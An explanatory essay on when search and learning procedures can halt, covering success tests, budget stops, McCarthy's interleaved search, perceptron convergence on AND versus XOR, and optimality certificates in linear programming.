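# Whether a learning procedure can halt without a reliable success test, and what a yes-or-no goal check requires

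## What is a success test, and what does it mean for a learner to halt?

People, animals and computers solve many problems by producing a possible answer and then checking whether it works. Computer scientists call the simplest form of this generate-and-test. A generator produces candidates, or possible solutions, one after another, such as codes for a lock, computer programs, scientific hypotheses or rules for steering a robot. A success test, also called a goal check, determines whether each candidate meets the goal and returns yes or no. Machine-learning researchers usually call an automatic success test a verifier. Learning procedures also generate and test candidates, but they use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, whereas a plain search follows an order fixed beforehand.

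The generator and the test need very different knowledge. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated this in *The Puzzle Principle*, a short chapter of his book *The Society of Mind*, with a robot that has boards, nails and a stream to cross. Nobody has to explain bridges to the robot. Its generator joins the boards in every possible arrangement, most of them senseless, and its test checks whether the arrangement spans the stream. If the test checked whether the arrangement holds back the water, the same generator would build dams. The test lets the robot recognise a bridge but doesn't speed up the search. Minsky supposed that there were a thousand ways to join two boards, a million to join three and a billion to join four, so the robot would need an inconceivably long time to reach a workable bridge.

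### A lock with four wheels

A lock has four wheels, each carrying the digits 0 to 9, and only one of the 10,000 possible codes is right. The lock clicks when the wheels show the right code and gives no other sign, so a code with three correct digits produces the same silence as a code with none. The owner has forgotten the code and attached a motor that turns the wheels through all the possibilities. In this example, the motor is the generator and the click is the success test.

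If every code is equally likely to be right and the motor never repeats one, the right code is equally likely to come up on any try, whatever order the motor uses. The average number of tries is therefore (1 + 2 + … + 10,000) / 10,000 = 5,000.5, and the maximum is 10,000. At three seconds a try, the search takes a little over four hours on average and eight hours and twenty minutes at most.

A motor that picked a code at random each time, regardless of earlier picks, would need 10,000 tries on average, with no upper limit on the number of tries. After 10,000 tries, there would still be a 37 percent chance that it had not picked the right code. But if it stopped only at the click, it would never stop on a wrong code.

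### Three events that look like one

In everyday speech, "finding the code" covers three events: the wheels show the right code, the motor stops, and the procedure gets grounds for stopping, meaning information from which it follows that the right code has come up. When the click works and the motor responds to it, all three happen within a second of each other, so they are easy to mistake for a single event. If part of the arrangement is missing, they no longer all happen together.

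Suppose the right code is 4729, the motor counts upwards from 0000, and grease has silenced the click. On try 4,730 the wheels show 4729, and three seconds later they show 4730. The procedure reached the right code but kept going because, without the click, it had no signal to stop.

Stopping without the other two is the easiest case to arrange. Suppose the battery dies after 1,000 tries, with the wheels at 0999. That code is wrong, and the greased lock's silence is no evidence of whether any earlier code was right.

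It takes a stranger accident to have grounds without the other two. Suppose the click works and a microphone feeds it to a recorder, but nobody has connected the recorder to the motor. By the time the wheels reach 6000, the recording contains all the information needed to stop the motor and go back to 4729, but the motor is still running and the wheels show a wrong code. Programmers make the same mistake when they write a loop that computes the result of a test and never acts on it.

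The most deceptive case is a procedure that stops on the right answer without grounds for stopping. If a timer happens to cut off the greased lock's motor after 4,730 tries, the motor stops on the correct code, 4729, and an onlooker who knew the code would call this a success. But nothing in the procedure distinguishes this stop from one at 4728. If whoever sets the timer has no information about the code, the chance that the motor stops on the right one is 1 in 10,000, whatever the setting. The chance that the motor has already passed the right code, however, rises with the length of the run and reaches about one half by 5,000 tries.

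### Stopping on success and stopping on a budget

A procedure stops on success when it halts because the success test returned yes. It stops on a budget when it halts because it has used up a preset number of steps, hours or dollars, regardless of what it has found. Whether a learner can halt without a reliable success test is an interesting question only for stops on success. A budget can halt any procedure, even one that could never reach its goal, so the fact that a procedure stopped doesn't by itself show whether it reached the goal.

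In practice, most systems have both a success test and a budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave AI systems 68 conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The success test is whether a system proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. The budget is one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time, according to Epoch AI (2026), the research organisation that runs the benchmark. One of the five systems evaluated, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent).

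A proof that Lean accepts settles a conjecture, but an attempt that runs out of money leaves it open. Epoch AI counts 17 of the problems as solved since the launch, with or without AI. On at least 15 of those, GPT-6 Astra's attempt ended without a solution even though one could be found.

The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning, where many programmers got it wrong for years. A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions in an environment and changes its behaviour to collect more reward, a number it receives after each action. The program learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, so the policy is the candidate.

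Gym, a widely used software library, and its successor Gymnasium provide practice environments for such learners. Older versions of Gym set a single flag, "done", at the end of each attempt, or episode, whether the learner had reached an end that belonged to the task or an outside time limit had expired. A separate field recorded which had happened, but many programmers did not know about it. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the developers replaced the flag with two, "terminated" for an end within the task and "truncated" for a cut-off from outside.

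The reason lies in how these programs learn. Many of them keep an estimate of how much future reward each action promises, and after each step they correct it towards a target:

target = reward just received + discount factor × best estimate for the next situation

The second term is zero if the task has really ended, because there is no next situation, but it should stay if a time limit cut the attempt short. For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for going through a door, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a time limit that expires just as the robot arrives one move away from the door. The correct target for that last step is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A program that treats every "done" as a true ending uses 0 instead, so it learns that walking up to the door is worthless. In July 2022 the developers looked at the top four tutorials in a Google search for DQN, a standard algorithm of this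 type, and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

"Terminated" is still a broader term than "success". Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists task success, task failure and a robot falling over as examples of termination. The flag also applies to a single episode, whereas learning spans many. A robot that gets through the door has finished that episode, perhaps by luck, so deciding whether its policy is good enough to stop training requires a separate test.

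### Progress and training error

A progress signal is feedback that a procedure is getting closer to its goal before it gets there. For example, a faulty combination lock might click as each wheel reaches its correct position. Such feedback can greatly shorten a search, but it doesn't show that the procedure has reached the goal. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky imagined a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two trial results. He pointed out that a comparator alone sets no goal. If its choices are consistent with one another, we can at least speak of progress and ask the machine to do the best it can within a time limit, in which case it stops because time has run out.

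A procedure that halts when progress stops may not have reached its goal. Hill-climbing, for example, makes small changes to a candidate, keeps those that help, and halts when none does. Minsky noted that it may stop at a false peak, which is better than everything near it but still short of what is wanted. He thought that on really hard problems it usually runs into trouble before reaching a peak, because most small changes make no difference and the occasional one makes a large difference. The four-wheel lock is an extreme case. All 9,999 wrong codes give the same result, so a hill-climber that starts at 0000 and halts when no neighbouring code is better will halt there unless one of the neighbouring codes is correct.

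A progress signal becomes a success test once someone sets a threshold and counts any score above it as a yes. The test is good if the threshold matches the goal. Choosing the threshold is simple for the faulty lock, where the goal is four wheels out of four. It is much less obvious what score should count as success for a walking robot or an essay.

The error that a learner reduces in training is also different from a success test. Most machine-learning programs adjust a large set of internal numbers to reduce their error on a collection of examples. For example, a program might learn to predict a lock's code from its serial number by training on fifty locks whose codes the manufacturer has supplied. Its error is the number of those fifty codes that it gets wrong. Training brings this error to zero, but that doesn't show that the program can predict the code of any other lock. A table that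 merely stored the fifty codes and gave 0000 for every other serial number would also have zero error. If the goal is to open a fifty-first lock, the success test is to try the predicted code on that lock and see whether it opens.

### When the test itself errs

Most success tests are sometimes wrong, in one of two ways. A false positive is a wrong candidate that the test accepts, and a false negative is a right candidate that it rejects. Minsky's bridge test could produce false positives if the real aim were to get a person across, since a single thin board may span a stream but snap when someone steps on it.

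The rates for the two kinds of mistake have different denominators. Suppose the owner uses a microphone to detect the click in a noisy workshop. The owner tries the 9,999 wrong codes, and for ten of them the microphone registers some other noise as a click. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that the test accepts, here 10 out of 9,999, or about 0.1 percent. Then the owner sets the right code a hundred times, and the microphone detects the click 97 times. The true positive rate, the share of right candidates accepted, is 97 percent, and the false negative rate is the remaining 3 percent. A low rate of one kind of mistake doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other. A microphone that reported a click every time would have no false negatives, but it would be useless because it would also accept every wrong code.

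The two mistakes also affect a procedure that stops on success in different ways. A false positive makes it halt with a wrong answer and apparent grounds for it. If the test instead rejects the right answer, the procedure keeps searching, and it will never return to that answer if it doesn't repeat candidates. Even a very strict test can miss good work in a somewhat similar way. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists among the benchmark's limitations that writing a result in Lean is a burden on top of the mathematics. A system that found a valid argument in ordinary mathematical prose but failed to write it in Lean would get the same score as a system that found nothing.

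## Why does trial and error run on when nothing signals success?

Minsky used his bridge-building robot to illustrate *The Puzzle Principle*, the claim that a computer can use trial and error to solve even problems whose answers its programmers don't know, "provided only that we have a way to recognize when the problem is solved". He was answering the argument that machines can never be creative because they do only what their programmers tell them to do. The robot may succeed with a design that none of its programmers had thought of.

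This claim depends mainly on its proviso, but it also requires two conditions that it leaves unstated. The problem must have a solution, and the test must eventually give an answer. Another founder of artificial intelligence, John McCarthy, had examined both conditions thirty years earlier.

### McCarthy's search procedure

McCarthy wrote *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* in the summer of 1952 and published it in 1956. He begins by calling a problem well defined if there is a test that confirms a right solution in a finite number of steps. If a proposed solution is wrong, the test may report this or run indefinitely. He added that some worthwhile problems fall outside the definition, such as those with more or less satisfactory answers and no way to tell whether a better one can be found.

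A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that can carry out any computation a real computer can. Because such a machine can perform any test, McCarthy could state every well-defined problem in the same form, as finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. With the four-wheel lock, the input is a code, the output is a click or silence, and the problem is to find the code that produces a click. The "inversion" in the title means working backwards from output to input.

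McCarthy's procedure tries the whole numbers in order. Any text, proof or program can be written as a whole number, so the list includes every possible candidate. If a solution exists, the procedure reaches it after finitely many tries, the test confirms it, and the procedure halts. If no solution exists, the procedure "will never know enough to give up", because at any point it has tried only finitely many numbers, and their failure doesn't rule out a solution later in the list.

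No machine can recognise every problem that has no solution. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. Take any program and build a test that accepts the number n if the program halts within n steps. The test always finishes, because it runs the program for only n steps, and some number passes it if and only if the program halts. If a machine could recognise every problem without a solution, running it alongside McCarthy's search would determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

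A general time limit is impossible for the same reason. It would have to give, for every problem, a number of steps after which we could stop a search that had found nothing, knowing it would never succeed. McCarthy pointed out that no computable function of the problem can provide such a bound. Limits exist for particular kinds of problem, but they have to come from knowledge about those kinds.

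### Interleaving the tests

McCarthy's definition allows a test to run forever on a wrong candidate, so a searcher that waits for each test to finish can get stuck. To avoid this, he limited the number of steps for each test and raised the limit as the search went on. He left the exact order open. In one order that works, the searcher runs the test on candidate 1 for one step in round 1, on candidates 1 and 2 for two steps each in round 2, on candidates 1 to 3 for three steps each in round 3, and so on.

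Suppose the test never finishes on candidate 2, and the right answer is candidate 6, which the test needs 40 steps to confirm. A searcher that waits for each verdict never gets past candidate 2. The interleaving searcher spends at most 40 steps on candidate 2 in any of its first 40 rounds, and it confirms candidate 6 in round 40. By the end of that round, it has run at most 1² + 2² + … + 40² = 22,140 steps. Much of this work is repeated, but the search finds every solution the test can confirm.

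Interleaving can also serve as a backup for other methods. McCarthy noted that a machine with any other method of guessing can get the same guarantee if it tests its conclusions and spends a small fraction of its time trying the integers in order. The slow search continues even if the other method fails.

The guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes. McCarthy compared his procedure to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order, and in a 1982 commentary he recalled that the idea hadn't seemed promising even at the time. He complained that such methods include no measure of partial success, which we have called a progress signal. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky called well-defined problems trivial "in one sense", because blind exhaustive search would eventually find any solution that exists. He then estimated that searching all the paths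 through chess would involve about 10¹²⁰ move choices. A computer made from every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to go through them. So even with a good test, an existing solution and a finite list of candidates, a search can run for longer than anyone can wait.

### Three causes of an endless run

Other searches would not end even with unlimited time, because the searcher has no test, the problem has no solution, or the test itself doesn't finish. These three causes look the same from outside, since we see only a machine that is still running.

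Without a test, the searcher moves past the solution, as the motor did on the greased lock, because nothing stops it. If that motor picks codes at random, 28,800 times a day, it lands on the right code about three times a day on average and leaves it three seconds later. If we stop it at an arbitrary moment, the chance that the wheels show the right code is 1 in 10,000, whether it has run for a minute or a year. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had used the term "ultrastability" for a property of machines that search for a workable state. Minsky doubted that the idea was useful, because it seemed to him little more than the property of searching "until something stops it".

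In other cases the test works, but there is no solution. Suppose a factory error has set one wheel's correct position halfway between 4 and 5. The lock would click for the right code, but the wheels cannot show it. Counting upwards from 0000 can prove that no available code works, because 10,000 silent tries exhaust the list. Somebody must still program the motor to stop there, or it will start again at 0000. Picking codes at random can never prove this. If a right code did exist, 100,000 random tries would still have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing it. And if the candidates were passwords of any length, the list would never end, so even the systematic search would go on forever.

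A test that never finishes can block a search even if the solution is on the list. Suppose an electronic lock runs a program on each code before it clicks, and the code 0002 sends this program into an endless loop. A motor that tries the codes in order and waits for each result gets stuck on its third try, although 4729 would have opened the lock. The motor can avoid this by waiting one second at every code, then two seconds at every code, then three, and so on. If the lock needs five seconds to respond to 4729, it clicks in the fifth round. But if no code is right and the lock never rejects 0002, this motor also runs forever, despite having only 10,000 candidates, because no number of completed rounds can rule out a click at 0002 after a longer wait.

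Grease on the click therefore requires repairing the test, a looping test requires interleaving, and a problem without a solution requires a signal to give up. McCarthy's argument shows that no single method can supply this signal for every problem, but a method may exist for a narrower class of problems. The perceptron, a simple learner, is an example.

### The perceptron on AND and XOR

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. In its simplest form it takes a few numbers as input and answers yes or no. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, it computes

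score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are its weights (b is a kind of threshold), and together they form the candidate. Geometrically, the weights draw a straight line across the plane, with the yes answers on one side and the no answers on the other.

The perceptron learns from examples with known answers, going through them one at a time. It leaves the weights alone when its answer is right and makes a correction when its answer is wrong or the score is exactly zero. If the right answer was yes, it adds x₁ to w₁, x₂ to w₂ and 1 to b. If the right answer was no, it subtracts the same amounts. Its success test is a full pass through the examples without a mistake, after which it halts.

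We can run this by hand on two small tasks, with 1 for true and −1 for false. In AND, the right answer is yes only if both inputs are true. In XOR ("exclusive or"), it is yes if exactly one is true. Both runs start with all three weights at zero. The table shows the first pass, with the score before any correction and the weights (w₁, w₂, b) after it.

| Input | AND: right answer | Score | Weights after | XOR: right answer | Score | Weights after |
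|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | no | 0 | (−1, −1, −1) |
| (1, −1) | no | 1 | (0, 2, 0) | yes | −1 | (0, −2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | no | 2 | (1, 1, −1) | yes | −2 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| (−1, −1) | no | −3 | (1, 1, −1) | no | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

When learning AND, the perceptron makes three corrections in the first pass and then gets the fourth example right. In the second pass the scores are 1, −1, −1 and −3, all with the correct sign, so the learner halts. It had the right weights after the third correction, but nothing showed that they were right until it had checked them on all the examples.

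On XOR, every example leads to a correction, and the fourth correction brings the weights back to zero, so every later pass repeats the first exactly. The success test works correctly here, but the procedure never halts because no weights could pass it.

### Slow or impossible?

The order of examples doesn't explain why the perceptron stops on AND but runs endlessly on XOR. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that if some set of weights classifies all the examples correctly, as some do for AND, the perceptron finds such weights after finitely many corrections. This holds whatever weights it starts from, as long as every example keeps coming up. Researchers call such examples linearly separable, because a straight line (or its equivalent in higher dimensions) can separate the two groups. Novikoff remarked that this was one of the most often re-proved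 results in the field, and that unclear early proofs had led some "reasonable men" to doubt it.

The number of corrections has a limit that depends on two quantities. Treat each input as an arrow with an extra entry of 1 for the threshold, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, −1, 1). The radius R is the length of the longest such arrow. The margin γ measures how much room the best separating weights leave. To find it, we scale those weights to length 1 and take the score closest to zero, ignoring its sign. If the learner starts at zero, then

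number of corrections ≤ (R/γ)²

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a modern version of the proof, which compares two effects of a correction:

1. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of the best separating weights. After T corrections, the weights must therefore have a length of at least Tγ.
2. The learner makes a correction only when its score has the wrong sign or is zero, so the correction never points in the same general direction as the current weights. It therefore adds at most R² to their squared length, which is at most TR² after T corrections.

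Together, these two inequalities give T²γ² ≤ TR², and dividing by Tγ² gives T ≤ R²/γ². If T were larger, the lower bound on the length of the weight vector would exceed the upper bound.

For AND, every arrow has length √3, so R² = 3. The weights (1, 1, −1) are the best possible and give γ² = 1/3. The perceptron can therefore make at most 3 ÷ (1/3) = 9 corrections, and it made three in the run above. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that a bound on mistakes also bounds the number of passes. Every pass before the last contains at least one mistake, so on AND the learner needs at most ten passes, whatever order the examples come in.

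The learner can't use the bound to decide when to give up, because it doesn't know the margin. If it knew that AND's margin was the smallest possible for its type of task, a tenth correction would prove that a task of that type had no solution. The learner can calculate R from the examples, but γ depends on the best separating weights, and it is still trying to find weights that separate the examples at all. A smaller margin is always conceivable, and halving the margin quadruples the bound, so even a million corrections are compatible with either an impossible task or a solvable one that has a very small margin.

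This is a difficulty even for small tasks. Sundgot and Gulliksen, in *The Perceptron Algorithm*, constructed solvable tasks on which the number of corrections grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs. Let n be the number of inputs plus one for the threshold. For inputs of 1 and −1, and for n = 4, 8, 16 and so on, they proved that some solvable task needs at least (n/4)^(n/2) corrections, whatever the order of the examples. With 31 inputs, the minimum is 8¹⁶, or about 281 trillion. At a million corrections a second, the learner would take almost nine years, although the task has only 32 examples. This result is compatible with Hardt and Recht's observation that the mistake bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because the bound depends on the margin, which shrinks extremely fast in these tasks as inputs are added.

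Sundgot and Gulliksen also derived an upper limit that doesn't require the margin. A perceptron that starts at zero and has inputs of 1 and −1 makes at most n⁴((n − 1)/4)^(n−1) corrections on any solvable task. For two inputs, n is 3 and the limit is 20, so a 21st correction proves that the task is impossible. XOR causes four corrections per pass, so the 21st comes at the start of the sixth pass. For 31 inputs, however, the limit is about 4 × 10³³ corrections. Reaching it at the same speed would take far longer than the age of the universe, so the limit provides a signal to give up only in principle.

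### Two better signals to give up

*On the boundedness of an iterative procedure for solving a system of linear inequalities* (Block and Levin, 1970) proves that the weights stay within a fixed distance of the origin as corrections accumulate, even if no solution exists. Unlimited growth in the weights therefore cannot serve as an earlier warning that a task is impossible, but the bound makes another kind of warning possible.

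If the inputs are whole numbers and the weights start at zero, the weights will always be whole numbers. Only finitely many such weights lie within a fixed distance of the origin, so on an impossible task the learner must eventually return to earlier weights. If the examples always come in the same order, the weights at the start of a pass determine everything that happens in it. A learner that begins two passes with the same weights, with at least one correction in between, will therefore repeat itself forever. It can detect this by recording its weights at the start of each pass. On XOR it would stop after the first pass, when the weights are back at (0, 0, 0).

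Even with examples in random order, if the learner returns to earlier weights after at least one correction, this proves that no weights can separate the examples. The corrections in between must add up to zero. Separating weights would give each of those corrections a positive score, but the scores must also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Random order does prevent a predictable cycle, since the learner may take a different route from the same weights next time.

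The drawbacks of this method are that the return may come very late, and may never come if the inputs are arbitrary decimals, because infinitely many different weights can then fit within the same distance. Harks (2026) warns in *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* that trajectories of this general kind can stay bounded without being periodic.

The alternative is to decide whether the task has a solution without running the perceptron. Each example sets one condition on the weights, and linear programming, a standard family of methods for problems with linear conditions, can determine whether any weights meet all of them. It always finishes, either with weights that work or with a proof that none do. For XOR the proof is short enough to check by hand. The four examples require:

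- −w₁ − w₂ − b > 0
- w₁ − w₂ + b > 0
- −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
- w₁ + w₂ − b > 0

The left-hand sides sum to zero, so adding the four conditions gives 0 > 0. No weights can satisfy all four, so training will fail whatever the order of examples and however long it runs. Harks states the general rule that, if we reverse the sign of every arrow whose right answer is no, the task has a solution exactly when no weighted average of the resulting arrows is zero. For XOR, the plain average of the four arrows is zero.

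The perceptron tests one set of weights at a time, so it would have to fail infinitely many times to rule out every set. The four inequalities can rule out all of them at once because linear conditions have a simple, well-understood structure. McCarthy's search relied on no such knowledge of its problem, so it had no basis for proving that no solution existed.

### Examples the perceptron hasn't seen

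As with the fifty locks, a clean pass shows only that the weights are right for the examples in it. The weights could still be wrong for other examples. For AND this makes no difference, because the four examples are the only possible inputs.

Suppose instead that we train a perceptron on XOR but leave out the last example, (−1, −1). The run begins like the one in the table, and after three corrections the weights are (−1, −1, 1). In the second pass the scores are −1, 1 and 1, all with the correct sign, so the learner halts. The missing example then scores 3, the largest of the four scores, so the learner answers yes when the correct answer is no. A different order of examples or a longer run wouldn't have prevented this. No weights are right for all four examples of XOR, so any perceptron that gets three of them right must get the fourth wrong.

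## What must a yes-or-no goal check be able to do?

The perceptron trained on only three of the four XOR examples passed its success test and halted, but its weights were wrong for the fourth. A procedure that stops on success therefore needs a check with several properties, which we can group by what they ensure.

To halt at all, the procedure needs a check that:

- uses only what the procedure can observe
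- answers yes to a right candidate within a finite time
- ends the search when it answers yes

To halt correctly, it also needs a check that:

- never accepts a wrong candidate
- has a line between yes and no that somebody drew before the search began

For practical use, the cost of one check times the number of tries must be affordable.

Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of artificial intelligence, gave a similar list in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), where he asked what makes a problem "well structured". His first condition was a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanical way to apply it. His last was that everything should need only practicable amounts of computation. He didn't think the list could become a formal definition, partly because what is practicable depends on the power and patience of whoever is solving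 the problem.

### Why each requirement is on the list

"The wheels match the right code" describes the lock owner's goal exactly, but the owner can't use it as a check without knowing the code. The click is usable because it links the unknown code to a sound anyone can hear. Architects have a harder time because they must judge a house before it exists. They check drawings and models instead, but Simon pointed out that these predict the finished building imperfectly. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, although he surely didn't intend them to.

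A check has to return yes within a finite time, but it never has to return no, because McCarthy's interleaved search works even if tests run forever on wrong candidates. The check doesn't have to accept every right candidate either. Minsky's robot can stop at any sound bridge, so its test can miss some of them as long as it accepts one that the generator will reach. The lock has only one right code, so its test must accept that code.

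A microphone that signals a click at every code meets all the requirements for halting, but it stops the motor at 0000, which is almost certainly the wrong code. A halt is evidence of success only if the check is also required to reject every wrong candidate. Many real checks occasionally accept a wrong one, and the damage depends on how often they do so and how many wrong candidates they test.

The line must be drawn beforehand so that it is possible for every code to fail the check. Suppose the click is faint, so the owner records the loudness at each of the 10,000 codes and decides afterwards that the loudest sound must have been the click. Some code will be the loudest even if grease has silenced the lock completely, so this rule picks out a code whether or not the recording contains a click. If the owner had first measured the click on a similar lock and set the line at that loudness,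 the recording could have contained no yes at all, and a yes would have been evidence of a click.

The last requirement concerns the total search time, which is the time per check multiplied by the number of checks, so reducing either one helps. At three seconds a try, the whole lock takes eight hours and twenty minutes, but at an hour a try it would take more than a year. McCarthy remarked that knowing a property of the solution is useful mainly when it gives us a new way to list the candidates that have the property, rather than just another test to apply. For example, suppose the owner remembers that the code starts with 4. Running the motor only from 4000 to 4999 takes at most fifty minutes, but the search is no shorter if the motor still turns through every code and the owner uses this memory only to discard the wrong ones.

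### Four goals

The table compares four goals from real problems by whether a check can confirm a correct candidate and detect a wrong one.

| Goal | Checking a candidate | Confirming a right one | Exposing a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers | Multiply and compare | Easy | Easy |
| Find a round tour of 20 towns shorter than 500 km | See that it visits every town once, then add up the distances | Easy | Easy |
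| Find the shortest tour of the 20 towns | Compare it with all other tours, or find a proof that none is shorter | No short proof known in general | Easy once someone finds a shorter tour |
| Write a program that is correct on every input | Run it on some inputs | Impossible by trying inputs if there are infinitely many | Easy once someone finds an input on which it fails |

Factoring meets every requirement if the number is small. A search that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on as divisors of 8,051 succeeds on its 82nd try, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. McCarthy's advice about listing candidates also applies here. Because 8,051 ends in 1, no divisor can be even or end in 5, and a search that skips those numbers needs only 33 tries.

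For large numbers, the check stays fast, but the search takes too long to be practical. A computer can multiply two 100-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but someone who had only the product and tried one divisor after another would need at least about 10⁹⁹ tries. Much faster methods use the structure of whole numbers, but these too become impractical when the numbers are long enough. RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on this difference between checking and finding. Simon described the same difference in logic. A mechanical proof checker is an excellent test, but the theorem-proving programs of his day usually failed on difficult theorems because they had too many possibilities to search.

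It is just as easy to check whether a round tour of twenty towns is shorter than 500 kilometres, because this only requires adding up twenty distances. Finding such a tour by blind search could take a very long time, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours.

If the goal is the shortest tour rather than one shorter than 500 km, adding up the distances is no longer a sufficient check. Suppose the distances are whole kilometres and a search has found a tour of 480. It is the shortest only if no tour of 479 kilometres or less exists, so confirming it means ruling out all the others. Going through them at a million tours a second would take more than 1,900 years. Nobody has found a kind of proof that stays short for every map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though they haven't been able to prove this.

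The last goal has the same lopsided form, but with infinitely many cases to rule out. Suppose a program is meant to identify leap years and answers yes for every multiple of four. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so it would pass a test on each of those 199 years. It fails on 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That one failure is enough to prove the program wrong, even after 199 passes that could not prove it right.

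Even a finite number of inputs may be too many to check one by one. A program that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible input pairs. McCarthy (1996) made a similar point about the IBM 7090, a large computer of the early 1960s, in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, first published at that time. Since the machine has finitely many states, it must eventually repeat one, but anyone waiting for this "is in for a very long wait".

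McCarthy described debugging as testing a program "on cases one hopes are typical, until it seems to work", a hope he called often vain. He proposed that programmers should instead prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do, and have a computer check the proof. The candidate is then a program with a proof attached, which is easy to check because a proof has finitely many steps even if it covers infinitely many inputs. For instance, a proof about the leap-year program would have to cover century years as a class, and it would fail at that step.

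A proof checks only that a program matches its specification, so it can't catch a mistake in the specification. Some correct programs may also have no proof. McCarthy noted that, by a result of the logician Kurt Gödel, every mathematical theory of computation leaves some true statements without a proof, though he expected these to be sweeping statements that programmers would seldom need. A search for programs with proofs might therefore miss some correct programs, but it would still be safe to stop at its first yes.

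### Goals that come in degrees

Some goals can be met to different degrees. A tour can be longer or shorter, for example, and a design better or worse. To give such a goal a yes-or-no check, we have to decide how good a result must be to count as success. One choice is to require the best possible result, such as the shortest tour. McCarthy noted that such a problem is not well defined if nobody can tell within a reasonable time whether the answer already found can be improved.

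This remark is stricter than his definition because it requires a test that finishes in "reasonable time", not just in a finite number of steps. The shortest-tour problem is well defined under the definition, since comparing a tour with all the others takes finitely many steps, but not under the remark if the only available test takes 1,900 years. The remark is the better guide for deciding when to stop.

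Chess poses the same difficulty. Simon observed that the "best move" is well defined in principle but takes far too much computation to find. A chess program therefore looks for the move that scores highest on an approximate measure of how good a position is, and that move may be far from the one that would win the game. Today's programs beat every human player, but in most positions they still rely on estimates because they cannot calculate to the end of the game.

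Setting a threshold for "good enough" avoids having to prove that an answer is the best. A delivery company might accept the first tour it finds under 500 kilometres. Simon called this "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. To check a tour, the company only has to add up its distances, and it doesn't need to know anything about the tours it hasn't examined.

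The hard part is then choosing the threshold. If one tour in a thousand is under 500 kilometres, a search that picks tours at random needs a thousand tries on average to find one. If the company sets a threshold that only one tour in a million meets, the search needs a million tries on average. If no tour is short enough, the search never ends. A very generous threshold would stop the search almost at once, with a tour that wastes fuel every day. To choose well, the company needs some idea of what lengths are possible, which it may not have before it starts.

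People often deal with this by adjusting the standard as they search. In Simon's account of satisficing, they lower it when they find few good options and raise it when they find many. This makes the search much more likely to end, but a yes then tells them less. If a company lowers its standard every hour until some tour passes, it learns only that the tour met that hour's standard, which depends partly on how long the company had been looking.

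### Proving that nothing better exists

Sometimes we can keep the goal of finding the best answer and still check it with little computation. This requires a certificate of optimality, a short proof that no candidate can do better. Linear programming can supply such certificates, just as it could prove that no weights solve XOR.

For example, a workshop has 40 boards and 50 hours of labour a week. A chair uses one board and two hours and earns $40. A table uses two boards and one hour and earns $50. If the workshop makes x chairs and y tables, neither of which can be negative, it wants the largest value of

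profit = 40x + 50y

under two conditions:

- x + 2y ≤ 40 (boards)
- 2x + y ≤ 50 (hours)

Somebody proposes making 20 chairs and 10 tables. This plan uses all 40 boards and 50 hours, and it earns 40 × 20 + 50 × 10 = $1,300. Using everything up doesn't prove the plan is the best. If tables earned $100 each, the same plan would earn $1,800, but 20 tables and no chairs would earn $2,000 and leave 30 hours unused.

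The proof comes from combining the two conditions. Multiply the one for boards by 20 and the one for hours by 10:

- 20x + 40y ≤ 800
- 20x + 10y ≤ 500

Adding them gives 40x + 50y ≤ 1,300. The left-hand side is the profit, so no plan that satisfies both conditions can earn more than $1,300. The proposed plan earns exactly that, so it is optimal.

The certificate is the two multipliers, 20 and 10. Anyone can check it with a few multiplications and additions, without examining another plan or knowing how the workshop found this one. The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. Mathematicians have proved that every linear program with a best solution has multipliers that give a bound equal to the best value, as they do here.

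A bound is useful even before the search reaches it. If the workshop had found only the plan of 15 chairs and 12 tables, which earns $1,200, the same proof would show that this plan is at most $100 short of the best. The owner could then set the threshold by deciding whether gaining at most $100 a week was worth more searching, instead of guessing what is possible.

We can bound the length of tours in the same way, but here we need a lower bound. Every round tour uses two roads at each town, one to arrive and one to leave. If we add up the lengths of the two shortest roads at every town and halve the total, no tour can be shorter than that. We halve it because each road in a tour is counted twice, once at each end. Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 30 kilometres by 40. The two shortest roads at each town add up to 70 kilometres, so the bound is 4 × 70 / 2 = 140 kilometres.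 Driving around the edge of the rectangle also takes 140 kilometres, so this is the shortest tour.

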